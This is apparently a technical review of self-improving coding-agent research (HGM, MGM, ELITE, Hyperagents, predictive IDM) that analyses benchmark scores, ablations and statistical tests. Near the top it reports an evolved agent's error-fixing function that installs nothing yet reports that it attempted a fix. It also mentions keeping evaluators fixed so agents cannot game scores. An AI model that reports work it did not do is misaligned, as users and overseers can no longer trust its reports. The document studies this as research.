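Wang and colleagues gave HGM, the DGM and SICA the same seed agent and a budget of 800 task attempts. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, where the seed agent scored 40.0%, HGM reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, although SICA ran into repeated errors before it had used half its budget. HGM's lead over the DGM is only two tasks. On Polyglot, where the seed agent scored 20.3%, HGM reached 30.5%, the DGM 27.1% and SICA 25.4%, which is also too close to rank them. The difference in computing time is much clearer. HGM needed 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench and the DGM needed 1,231, partly because HGM keeps all its processors busy with separate edits and tests.

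In a larger experiment, HGM used 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The seed agent had only a tool for running shell commands, and the model was GPT-5 mini. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, but HGM had used results on these same tasks to guide its search. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench, including 207 that are not in Verified.

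| Agent and model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |

HGM's agent solved about 11 more of the unseen tasks than the seed agent, a gain of 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 on Verified. This is reasonable evidence that much of the improvement carries over to new tasks of the same kind. The agent also did as well as SWE-agent, a human-designed agent, when both used the same model.

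HGM's agent scored 8.7 points higher on the unseen tasks with GPT-5 than with GPT-5 mini, but there is no GPT-5 score for the seed agent, so the result doesn't show whether HGM's changes help with GPT-5. The paper's claim of "human-level performance" rests on the last two rows of the table, which differ by one task on the unseen set and use different models.

A search that keeps or drops whole agents can also keep useless code, because an agent's score doesn't show which parts of the agent contributed to it. Wang and colleagues show part of an evolved agent's code, including a function meant to resolve errors automatically. When a Python module is missing, the function notes that it "would attempt to install" the module, installs nothing, and reports that it attempted a fix.

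### Mendel Gödel Machine: evidence from other lineages

HGM improves the choice of parent, but each edit still starts from a single failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes most of the archive, which also records how the same agent did on other tasks and how other agents did on the same task. The paper's system, MGM, keeps HGM's method of choosing parents and adds two kinds of edit to the usual one.

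In the first kind of edit, the agent looks for a pattern across two of its own attempts at different tasks, at least one of them a failure. Suppose two failed tasks each depend on five parts of the scaffold and have two of those parts in common. If a single fault caused both failures, it must lie in one of the two shared parts. In the second kind, the agent compares its attempt with one made by an agent from another lineage. If the other agent succeeded, the difference between the attempts may show what was missing. The failing agent has to work out what the other did better and build it into its own code, because MGM does not copy code between lineages.

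These comparisons need lineages that have attempted the same tasks, so MGM gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed. It needs no additional test runs. Group-Evolving Agents, a 2026 system by Weng and colleagues, also shares experience between agents. According to Ren and colleagues, it searches over groups of agents, guided by novelty measured on tasks.

Liu and colleagues support the design with simulations, but MGM beats HGM in them only when they assume that a comparison leads to better repairs than a single failure does. The more important test is on benchmarks, where both systems used the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had 200 task attempts.

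| Test | Seed agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested on SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| The same agents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| The same agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Evolved and tested on Polyglot (60-task subset) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
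| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The last two rows are zero-shot tests, meaning the agents ran on the new benchmark without further editing. SWE-bench Multilingual has repositories in nine programming languages. The transfer from short exercises to large codebases is notable because the DGM's Polyglot agent showed little of this transfer. If each subset has 60 tasks, as the percentages suggest, MGM's agent solved six more tasks than the seed agent on Pro and eight more on Multilingual. Either gain alone could be luck, and the two together are only moderately convincing because they come from one evolved agent.

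When Liu and colleagues replaced the model, the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench Verified kept its advantage over the seed agent, which serves as a proper control here. But they tested on the same 60 tasks that had guided the search, so this is evidence only of transfer between models. The seed agent also did worse with both DeepSeek models than with the much smaller Qwen model. It may have suited the DeepSeek models badly, in which case part of the gain came from correcting that poor fit. The Polyglot scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 225 exercises, but these include the practice tasks, and much of the score may be due to the stronger model.

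MGM's score on the Polyglot subset fell to 79.7% without comparisons across tasks, less than two points above HGM's, and to 74.6% without comparisons across lineages, about three points below HGM's. The two kinds of edit may work well only together, or the full version may have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

### ELITE: combining edits without task scores

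In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, published in November 2026, Ren and colleagues removed task scores from the self-improvement loop. Their system, ELITE ("Explore-then-Integrate"), relies on the model's ability to find problems in code by reading it. Each generation has four steps.

1. The model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then writes seven hypotheses. Each one names a limitation, a way to fix it and the conditions that a finished fix must meet.
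2. The agent implements each hypothesis separately, always starting from the same parent. The result is seven children with one new feature each.
3. A script discards any child that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or changes files it isn't allowed to touch. The agent reads summaries of the remaining children, studies the code of one to three of them in full, and writes a new version of the parent that combines the features that work together.
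4. A stricter script runs the combined version through a few prepared scenarios. It checks, for example, that messages come in the right order and that the agent stops. If the new version fails, the parent stays for the next generation.

In one generation, the parent's shell tool did not report whether a command had failed, and it hung when a command printed too much text. One child fixed the first problem and another fixed the second. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output and the correct error code, which neither child could do.

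Combining can also correct a bad idea. One child had learned to replace text that only roughly matched what the agent asked for. When asked to change `timeout_s`, which was not in the file, it changed `timeout_ms` instead. The combined version allowed only differences in trailing spaces.

### What differences of one or two tasks can bear

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM in three independent runs of each system, all using the same seed agent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, while ELITE received no results from those tasks.

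| System | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Time to evolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours |

On SWE-bench Pro, HGM's agents solved 53 tasks on average, the DGM's 52 and ELITE's just over 51, compared with 36 for the seed agent. All three systems clearly improved, but these results can't establish a ranking, because the averages differ by less than two tasks out of 60, with each task worth 1.7 points, and OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. ELITE's result is still strong because it reached about the same level without task scores, and only the other two systems had practised on these tasks.

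On the transfer benchmarks, each task counts for two points. ELITE's agents solved four more Verified tasks than HGM's and two or three more Polyglot tasks. On both benchmarks, each of the three ELITE runs beat all three HGM runs, so the difference on these tasks is probably real. It might not hold on other tasks, because every run used the same 50, and all the Verified ones come from Django and Sphinx. With Qwen-3.7-Plus as the model, ELITE again came last of the three on Pro and first on the other two benchmarks. However, its lead on Verified was little more than one task, and the DGM and HGM had only one run each.

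The DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks they practised on and almost nothing elsewhere, so they seem to have adapted to the practice tasks. Ren and colleagues' variants of ELITE, described below and each run once, complicate this explanation.

| Variant | Uses task scores | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit per generation, nothing to combine | no | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
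| Model picks one of seven children | no | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Model compares children in pairs | no | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| Highest-scoring child wins | yes | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

The variant with one edit per generation received no scores, yet it gained over 20 points on Pro and nothing on the other benchmarks. Adapting to Pro scores therefore can't explain why the gain was limited to Pro. More likely, the seed agent had weaknesses that mattered mostly on Pro, and any competent series of edits would repair them. The poor transfer of the DGM and HGM may have the same cause. Using scores to choose among the seven children gave the best result on Pro, so scores do help on the tasks they come from.

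ELITE's time savings depend partly on the settings, since HGM ran up to 20 jobs at once and the DGM made one edit at a time. Token use depends less on these settings. ELITE used about 80 million tokens, compared with 2.1 billion for HGM and 2.9 billion for the DGM, and it cost \$8 instead of \$30 or \$45. ELITE used fewer tokens because it ran no task attempts during the search, while HGM and the DGM each ran about 800.

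The seed agent in these experiments was about as basic as the one in the DGM paper, so a model reading its code had plenty of faults to find. Ren and colleagues also started ELITE from mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. In a single run, its score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. The gain on Pro is less than half of ELITE's gain from the basic seed agent, while the gains on the other two benchmarks are about the same size. The three gains amount to only seven, four and three tasks, but they suggest that the method can find faults in better scaffolds too.

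### What happens without the checks

When Ren and colleagues removed both checks, the average scores over three runs fell to 59.4% on Pro, 51.3% on Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot. The agents were no better than the seed agent on Pro and much worse on the other two benchmarks. ELITE keeps no archive, so if a damaged version gets through, every later version descends from it, and it has to make the next repair itself.

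In one run, the checks rejected seven of 48 children, six of them because of a false alarm. They also can't detect when a working agent gets worse at its job. Over ten generations of that run, ELITE accepted five new versions, two of which lowered the score on Pro. Ren and colleagues found this only by testing the versions afterwards. Using ELITE without such tests would save the cost of scoring, but the user would not know which version to keep.

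### Only coding benchmarks

HGM, MGM and ELITE have been tested only on programming tasks. The tests cover different languages, codebases and models, but in all of them an agent edits code and a program checks the result. Liu and colleagues say their findings don't establish transfer to agents that do other work, and Ren and colleagues leave tasks such as web search to future work.

The three methods might not carry over to other domains equally well. HGM's estimate needs only scores for an agent's descendants, which could come from a task such as summarising contracts. It doesn't assume that an agent good at its task is also good at editing itself. MGM needs records of attempts that a model can compare. ELITE depends on a model finding faults by reading the source code. A shell tool that hides error codes is clearly faulty whatever the task, but it is harder to tell from the code alone whether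 a prompt for judging essays is too lenient.

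## Hyperagents: letting the agent rewrite the part that improves it

The DGM and its successors evolve coding agents, whose skill at repairing programs also helps them repair themselves. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, extends the DGM to tasks without this overlap, such as judging research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, by letting the agent edit the procedure that produces new agents. The version of 3 November 2026 compares this system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), with the original DGM, a DGM adapted by hand, and two DGM-H variants that each lack one part.

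### Why self-improvement stalls outside coding

Using the DGM for paper review requires splitting the agent in two. A task agent reads papers and predicts whether a conference accepted them, while the coding agent becomes the meta agent and edits the code. The benchmark measures only the task agent, so a rising score no longer means that the next edit will be better too.

A second problem is that the DGM's diagnosis prompt requires a patch and test results, which an agent that reviews papers doesn't produce. Running the search longer doesn't fix this mismatch because the prompt is fixed.

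Zhang and colleagues put the task agent and the meta agent into a single program that edits itself, which they call a hyperagent. This avoids the regress of adding a third agent to improve the meta agent, since the third agent would then be the fixed part.

This solves the second problem more fully than the first. The DGM-H still chooses parents by their task scores and how many working children they have, so a better meta agent doesn't improve an agent's chance of being chosen until its descendants solve more tasks. HGM's estimate, which credits an agent with its descendants' results, would reward good editors more directly, but the DGM-H doesn't use it.

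### The seed and the loop

Zhang and colleagues kept the seed simple so that their own choices would not limit what could evolve. Its task agent inserts the input into a short prompt, calls the model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The file tool can already replace a single passage of text, a feature the DGM had to build for itself.

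The meta agent's entire prompt is a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, followed by the folder's location. The surrounding program also supplies the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but the prompt mentions neither, which matters for one of the ablations.

In simplified form, the loop is:

```
archive = [(seed, score(seed))]
repeat for T rounds:
    parents = select(archive)                  # fixed rule
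    for each parent in parents:
        child = parent.modify(parent, archive) # parent's own meta agent
        result = score(child)                  # tests the task agent
        if child still works:
            add (child, result) to archive
return archive
```

The call to `parent.modify` makes the system self-referential. The meta agent is part of the parent, so a child that inherits an improved meta agent will use it when the child becomes a parent. In the ablation with a fixed editor, the seed's meta agent makes every edit. Zhang and colleagues treat this ablation as a version of ADAS.

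### What the agent can and cannot change

| The agent can change | People keep fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The foundation model |
| How the program reads the model's answers | The tasks and their data |
| Tools | The evaluator |
| Memory and logging | The number of rounds |
| Error handling and control flow | The parent-selection rule |
| The number and order of model calls and retries | The time limit for each round |

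Agents can therefore change how they solve tasks and how they edit themselves, but not how they are scored or selected. Gödel Agent could also rewrite its own editor, but it had no archive. The DGM-H has one, so if a version damages its editor, the search can continue from other versions. Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator and the selection rule fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming the score, and to keep runs comparable.

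In an additional experiment, they did let the agent change the selection rule. The search began with random selection, and the most recently added agent chose the parents with whatever rule its code then contained. In all five runs, the meta agent soon replaced random selection with a variant of the upper confidence bound, a standard formula for dividing attention between options that have done well and options that have had few tries:

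$$\text{priority}_i = \tilde{a}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\tilde{a}_i$ is the agent's normalised score, $n_i$ is the number of its children, $N$ is the total number of children and $c$ is a weight. When $N$ is 20, the square root is 1.74 for an agent without children and 0.58 for one with eight. Several runs also raised $c$ by 40% when scores stopped varying. The formula is in many textbooks, so the model probably learned it in training rather than discovering it.

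The benefit was uncertain. Averaged over paper review and robot rewards, the seed agent scored 0.030 on the test tasks. The final agents scored 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. None of the differences between the rules was statistically significant, and the worst run under each of the other two rules scored below all five runs with random selection. Random selection achieved about four fifths of the handwritten rule's gain, so the choice of parents seems to matter less here than being able to branch from many versions.

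### Three domains for training

| Domain | The agent's answer | Training / validation / test tasks | Model that solves | Model that edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | A code patch | 60 / none / 165 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Paper review | Accept or reject | 100 / 100 / 100 | GPT-4o | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| Robot rewards | A reward function | 6 / none / 6 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |

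The agent may study results on the training tasks. Validation scores, or training scores where there is no validation set, guide the choice of parents and of the final agent. The papers to be reviewed come from ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences. An answer counts as correct if it matches the conference's decision, so the score measures agreement with reviewers rather than the quality of a review.

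In the robot domain, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. A learning algorithm trains the robot with that formula, and the evaluator then measures what the robot can do. The training task is to walk forward at a given speed, and the test task is to raise the torso as high as possible. Each "set" of six repeats a single task, so the result shows transfer from one robot task to one other.

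Zhang and colleagues ran Polyglot separately, for 80 rounds per run. They ran paper review and robot rewards together for 100 rounds per run, so one hyperagent had to handle both. They ran every method five times. They held back a fourth domain, mathematics grading, to test whether an evolved meta agent is useful on unfamiliar tasks.

### How the DGM-H compared with other systems

On Polyglot, the DGM-H's median score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on the 50 practice tasks and from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark. If the practice scores carried over to the full test, as in the DGM estimate, the success rate on the other 175 tasks rose from about 7% to 25%. This 18-point gain is close to the 20-point gain on the practice tasks, which suggests that the agent adapted little to those tasks in particular.

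The original DGM had gained a similar amount on the full benchmark. Its final score of 0.307 was higher than that of any of the five DGM-H runs, but the DGM-H started from a lower score and had no diagnosis prompt written for coding.

The comparison in the other two domains is more important. Each cell shows the median test score of the five runs, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
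|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-H, seed makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

With only five runs per method, each interval in the table shows the range from the method's worst run to its best, rather than an estimate of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues compute the intervals by repeatedly drawing five results at random, allowing repeats, and taking the median of each draw. The lowest result is the median in nearly 6% of draws, and the interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end.

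The human-made solution for paper review is the automatic reviewer from *The AI Scientist-v2*, a system that writes research papers. For robots it is a reward function based only on torso height, which makes the robot stand as tall as it can. The score of 0.348 is thus roughly what a standing robot earns, and all five DGM-H runs beat it. Jumping takes the torso higher, but the robot must first crouch and lose height. The DGM-H almost always produced rewards that led to jumping, while the customised DGM often got stuck at standing. The medians differ by only 0.024 despite this difference in behaviour.

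Customising the DGM, a step the DGM-H made unnecessary, took fairly little human work. The new diagnosis prompt has almost the same structure and wording as the original. It replaces the GitHub issue, patch and hidden tests with a task description and a report of the results, and it shows the model the task agent's code as well as the coding agent's. With these changes, the median on paper review rose from zero to 0.590.

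### What a score of zero means

The seed scored zero on paper review because it failed to return its verdict in the required format, so the evaluator marked every answer wrong. The score does not mean that GPT-4o knows nothing about papers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

One evolved agent predicted acceptance for 99% of the papers and was right on 49%, so about half of the papers must actually have been accepted. An agent that always gives the same valid answer would score about 0.5. Any agent that answers in the right form can therefore get roughly 50 of the 71 points that the DGM-H gained, and the remaining 20 or so reflect better judgement.

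The lead over the existing reviewer is even smaller, at eight papers out of 100. With this many papers, a score of 71% has a margin of error of about nine points, and the weakest DGM-H run scored below the existing reviewer. Several evolved agents beat that reviewer, but the evidence that the method reliably produces such agents is weak.

The answer format also changes how to interpret the ablations. When the seed's meta agent made every edit, most runs still scored zero after 100 rounds. A person could fix this problem by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as the one in the evolved task agent's code requiring the answer to be exactly "accept" or "reject".

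The seed's one-line prompt doesn't tell the model where to find earlier test results, which may explain this failure. Without those results, the model has little chance of noticing that every answer is in the wrong form. The evolved meta agents added code that reads the results and puts a summary in the prompt. The customised DGM, whose fixed prompt includes logs and a report, didn't have this problem.

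The ablation shows that letting the meta agent change helped, but not that the benefit came from anything more sophisticated than looking at the results. A useful control would be a fixed meta agent whose prompt includes the location of the results, and Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

A format failure in paper review could also lower an agent's robot score. An agent that gave no correct answer on its first ten papers did not proceed to the full evaluation in either domain. The system counted its remaining robot trials as zero, so an agent that showed promise in designing reward functions could still get a mediocre score.

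### How five runs produced p below 0.05

Zhang and colleagues report that the DGM-H significantly outperformed the original DGM and both ablations in both domains (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, $p < 0.05$). This test pairs the runs of two systems, ranks the differences between paired runs by size, and checks whether the positive and negative differences balance.

Five differences can have $2^5 = 32$ combinations of signs. If the systems were equally good, a given system would win all five pairs with probability $1/32$, or about 0.031. A two-sided test also counts the opposite outcome, which doubles the probability to 0.0625. An exact two-sided test on five pairs therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however large the differences are.

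Two other versions of the test can. One is the exact one-sided test, which gives 0.031. The other is a two-sided test that replaces the exact distribution with a normal curve. With five pairs, the sum of the ranks on the losing side has a mean of 7.5 and a variance of 13.75 if the systems are equal. When one system wins every pair, that sum is zero, so

$$z = \frac{0 - 7.5}{\sqrt{13.75}} \approx -2.02$$

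which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.043. The normal curve is a poor approximation for so few pairs. Zhang and colleagues name the test but not the version, so it isn't clear how they obtained their values.

The conclusion does not depend on this. The third run of one system has no obvious connection with the third run of another, so a test for independent groups fits the design better. In every comparison that Zhang and colleagues call significant, the worst run of the better system beats the best run of the other. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, and only two separate the groups completely. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore $2/252$, or about 0.008, which is stronger evidence than the paper reports.

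The difference between the DGM-H and the customised DGM was not significant in either domain. The ranges overlap, and five runs are enough to detect only large differences. The DGM-H may well be better, since its median was higher by 0.12 on paper review and 0.024 on robot rewards. In these runs, it did at least roughly as well without a hand-adapted diagnosis prompt.

### What the agents changed

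In paper review, an early version told the model to be a "rigorous and critical" reviewer. By generation 54, the meta agent had concluded from the results that such instructions about attitude were unreliable and a structured procedure worked better. It then wrote a two-stage procedure in which the task agent first looks for weaknesses with a checklist, then applies set rules, such as rejecting a paper with two or more significant weaknesses.

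The robot agent's most useful change was adding documentation. Many early reward functions failed because they used variables the simulator does not have. Generation 8 added a list of the available variables and some advice on writing rewards. Later versions added examples, typical ranges, and a warning not to use the robot's torques, which the model kept trying to read.

The meta agent also edited itself. It wrote a tracker for scores across generations, a file of notes for later versions, and a check for agents that give nearly everything the same label. It added advice to make ambitious changes when more than five rounds are left and cautious ones near the end.

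The notes show how these parts worked together. One entry recorded that generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but accepted only a quarter of them, while generation 64 judged 61% correctly with a better balance of acceptances and rejections. Generation 66 then accepted 94% of papers and got only 52% right. The meta agent attributed the drop to an overcorrection and wrote a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection and a target of rejecting 55% to 65% of papers.

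A drop to 52% with a 94% acceptance rate is a clear failure and useful to record. The gap between 63% and 61% is too small to mean anything, yet the notes list generation 55 as the most accurate and contain plans based on it. Persistent memory can preserve chance findings as well as real ones. None of the ablations removes only the memory or only the tracker, so the contribution of each is unknown.

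### Cost and equal effort

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 rounds on paper review and robot rewards use about 83.6 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Editing uses 33 million in total, and testing uses 0.506 million per round. The true figure may be higher, because the estimate covers 100 papers per round and agents that pass the first stage are also scored on a validation set. The estimate is still a small fraction of the 2.9 billion tokens that Ren and colleagues measured for a DGM search on SWE-bench Pro, because an agent can judge a paper in one model call but needs many to repair a large codebase.

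All methods received the same number of rounds but not the same number of tokens. An evolved meta agent may call the model more often within a round, up to the time limit, so some of the DGM-H's lead over the fixed editor could come from these extra calls. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which Zhang and colleagues think may be due to the fixed set of tasks.

### Predicting a change before testing it

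A hyperagent learns whether an edit was good only after the system has spent compute testing it. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, October 2026) adds a step that forecasts the result before the test. Its Improvement Dynamics Model (IDM) is a program that calls a frozen language model and involves no training. It reads the parent's code and results, the proposed edit and the archive, and estimates the outcome on each task.

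For a programming task, the IDM gives probabilities for four outcomes: the patch passes the tests, it fails them, the agent never finishes, or it finishes without producing a patch. The last three all score zero, but they call for different repairs. The system adds up the probabilities of success to predict the child's score $\hat{y}$, subtracts the IDM's average past error $b$, and asks the meta agent for a revision if

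$$\hat{y} - b < y_{parent}$$

Suppose a parent solved 40% of the first ten tasks, the IDM predicts 45% for its child, and past predictions were on average 8 points too high. The corrected prediction is 37%, which is below the parent's score, so the system shows the meta agent the prediction and lets it revise its edit once. The system then tests the child regardless of the new prediction.

The IDM's own code and instructions can change too. Every five rounds, the meta agent writes a new version, and the system compares its forecasts with those of the current version on the next five edits. The new version takes over only if its task forecasts have a lower loss and its predictions of the overall score are no less accurate once average bias is removed. For programming, the loss is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened:

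$$\ell = \sum_{c}(p_c - o_c)^2$$

where $o_c$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. On an exercise called "Beer Song", an early IDM gave a 57% chance of success and 34% of failing the tests. A later one gave 32% and 58%. The patch failed, so the loss fell from about 0.76 to 0.28.

Xie and colleagues ran each method five times, with 40 rounds per run. On Polyglot, o3-mini attempted the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the code. The researchers then tested the best agent from each run on 166 tasks not used in the search. The seed agent solved 27 tasks (16.3%), the median hyperagent solved 36 (21.7%), and the median agent evolved with predictions solved 49 (29.5%).

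The hyperagent's gain of 5.4 points is much smaller than the 18 points in the original experiment. Xie and colleagues ran half as many rounds, with a different seed prompt and a newer editing model. Their parent-selection formula also differs from the one Zhang and colleagues published, although they say they kept the rule from the released code. The published formula halves an agent's weight after its first child, while theirs reduces it by only 0.2% after the first child and 12% after four, so the search can return to the same few parents much more often.

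A full run of the version with predictions used about 170 million tokens, compared with 49 million for the plain hyperagent. Xie and colleagues therefore also compared the systems at equal token budgets, averaging the best score found so far over the course of the search. By this measure, predictions improved the result on the practice tasks by 10.9%. The gap of nearly eight points on unused tasks comes from full runs, in which the two systems used very different numbers of tokens.

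The meta agent might also do better simply because it gets a chance to revise its work. Xie and colleagues tested this with a version that asked it to revise every draft but gave it no forecast. The table shows the average quality of all the children across the 40 rounds, not just the best ones.

| Version | Average score on the first ten tasks | Rounds that reached full testing | Tokens (millions) |
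|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hyperagent | 17.0% | 5.0% | 49 |
| Revises every draft, no forecast | 29.3% | 35.0% | 139 |
| Revises some drafts, fixed IDM | 28.3% | 30.0% | 135 |
| Revises some drafts, evolving IDM | 29.5% | 45.0% | 170 |
| Revises every draft, evolving IDM | 36.5% | 57.5% | 208 |

A second look without a forecast accounts for nearly all of the gain in average score from 17.0% to 29.5%. Forecasts seem to help further when the meta agent revises every draft, but that version also uses the most tokens. The version that revises only some drafts had the highest median best score so far, but the 95% intervals for its lead over each of the three other versions with revisions include zero, whether compared at equal rounds or equal tokens. The experiment supports revising an edit before testing it, but doesn't show how much the forecast adds.

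In one example, a meta agent accidentally put part of a prompt outside its quotation marks, which broke the program, and ran out of tool calls before it could fix the error. The IDM predicted an 88% chance that the agent would not finish any given task. During the revision, the meta agent fixed the quotation marks, and the child solved 11 tasks. ELITE's script would have caught the same error without a forecast, by checking whether the code compiles.

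Some evidence suggests that the IDM's forecasts improve with experience. New versions had a lower loss than the current one in 19 of 28 comparisons on later Polyglot edits. If each comparison were a coin flip, a result at least this good would occur about one time in 23. The forecasts also depend on the content of the edit. When Xie and colleagues gave the IDM the edit as well as the parent's past results, its loss fell by about 16% on paper review and 20% on robot rewards.

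The gains were smaller outside coding. In joint runs on paper review and robot rewards, predictions raised the best-score-so-far measure by 5.9% for papers and 3.9% for the combined score. These figures come from validation papers and robot training trials, with no separate test set. On 100 unused test tasks in mathematics grading, the system with predictions got four more right than the plain hyperagent. It got another four right when it used an IDM that had already evolved on papers and robots. Xie and colleagues used the same transferred IDM in all five runs and had chosen it partly because it contained few rules specific to its original domains. The result therefore shows that one carefully chosen IDM was useful in another domain.

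## The Hyperagents transfer test: does skill at self-improvement carry over to a new domain?

The DGM-H's agents became better at the two tasks they practised together, reviewing papers and designing robot rewards. Their scores on those tasks don't measure whether they also became better at improving agents in general. To test this, Zhang and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to a domain new to the agents, grading olympiad mathematics, and measured how good a grader each could produce. STOP had included a small test of this kind, but only on algorithmic puzzles.

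The grading tasks come from IMO-GradingBench. Each one gives the agent a problem, an attempted solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines. The agent must return one of four grades: 7 (correct), 6 (almost correct), 1 (partial progress) or 0 (incorrect). A grade counts as right only if it matches a human expert's. There are 100 tasks each for training, validation and testing. OpenAI's o4-mini does the grading and Claude 4.5 Sonnet edits the code.

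### Scoring the editor

A hyperagent might succeed in mathematics because it arrives as a decent grader or because it is good at making graders. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. It takes a meta agent $M$, a starting task agent $A$, and a procedure $\mathcal{G}$ for choosing parents and producing new versions. $M$ may produce up to $k$ new task agents, $A^1, \dots, A^k$, from $A$ and its descendants. If $S_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the score on a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, then

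$$\text{imp@}k(M, A, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{T}) = \max_{1 \le i \le k} S_{\mathcal{T}}(A^i) - S_{\mathcal{T}}(A)$$

Subtracting $S_{\mathcal{T}}(A)$ removes whatever the starting task agent could already do. The experiments use $k = 50$.

$M$ has to stay frozen during the measurement. If it could rewrite itself, the result would mix the skill $M$ started with and the skill it gained during the test. The program therefore restores the original meta agent before every edit. This is the same set-up as the fixed-editor ablation in the main experiments, except that an evolved meta agent can replace the seed's.

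The formula takes the highest of $k$ scores, which would inflate the result if the best grader were chosen by its test score. For example, if ten graders are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the highest score on 100 tasks will be about 67 or 68 on average. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the best grader on the validation tasks and then reporting its test score.

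### Choosing which agents to move

Each search leaves a large archive, and its highest-scoring member need not be its best editor. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked one agent per run by how much its descendants improved on it. For an agent $i$ with score $\alpha_i$ and a set of descendants $D(i)$, the growth score is

$$G_\gamma(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|} \sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\,\gamma^{\,\mathrm{dist}(i,j)}$$

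where $\mathrm{dist}(i,j)$ is the number of generations between them. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.6, so a child's gain counts for 60% of its size, a grandchild's for 36%, and a gain ten generations later for less than 1%. The reasoning is that a distant descendant owes less to the original editor. Agents with fewer than three descendants are not eligible, because their averages would be too noisy.

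Here is an invented example with two candidates.

| Agent | Own score | First child | Second child | Grandchild | Growth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.096 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.012 |

For P, the discounted gains are $0.20 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, $0.10 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ and $0.30 \times 0.36 = 0.108$, which average 0.096. Q's children gain and lose the same amount, so only its grandchild contributes. P's average is well above Q's, although Q scores twice as high. HGM's estimate would rank Q above P, because it pools the scores of a lineage's members and ignores how much they have improved.

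The growth score uses only results from paper review and robot rewards, so choosing hyperagents by this score could not have exploited the mathematics tasks. But the five transferred hyperagents are the most promising editors from five searches, so a typical member of the archive might do worse.

### Transferred hyperagents against the controls

Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on the seed agent and on agents from their hand-customised version of the DGM. They chose the DGM agents using the same growth score. The table gives medians over five runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

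| Meta agent | Procedure | Best grader's test score | imp@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |
| Seed | DGM-H | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| From the customised DGM | DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.020) | 0.0 (0.0–0.010) |
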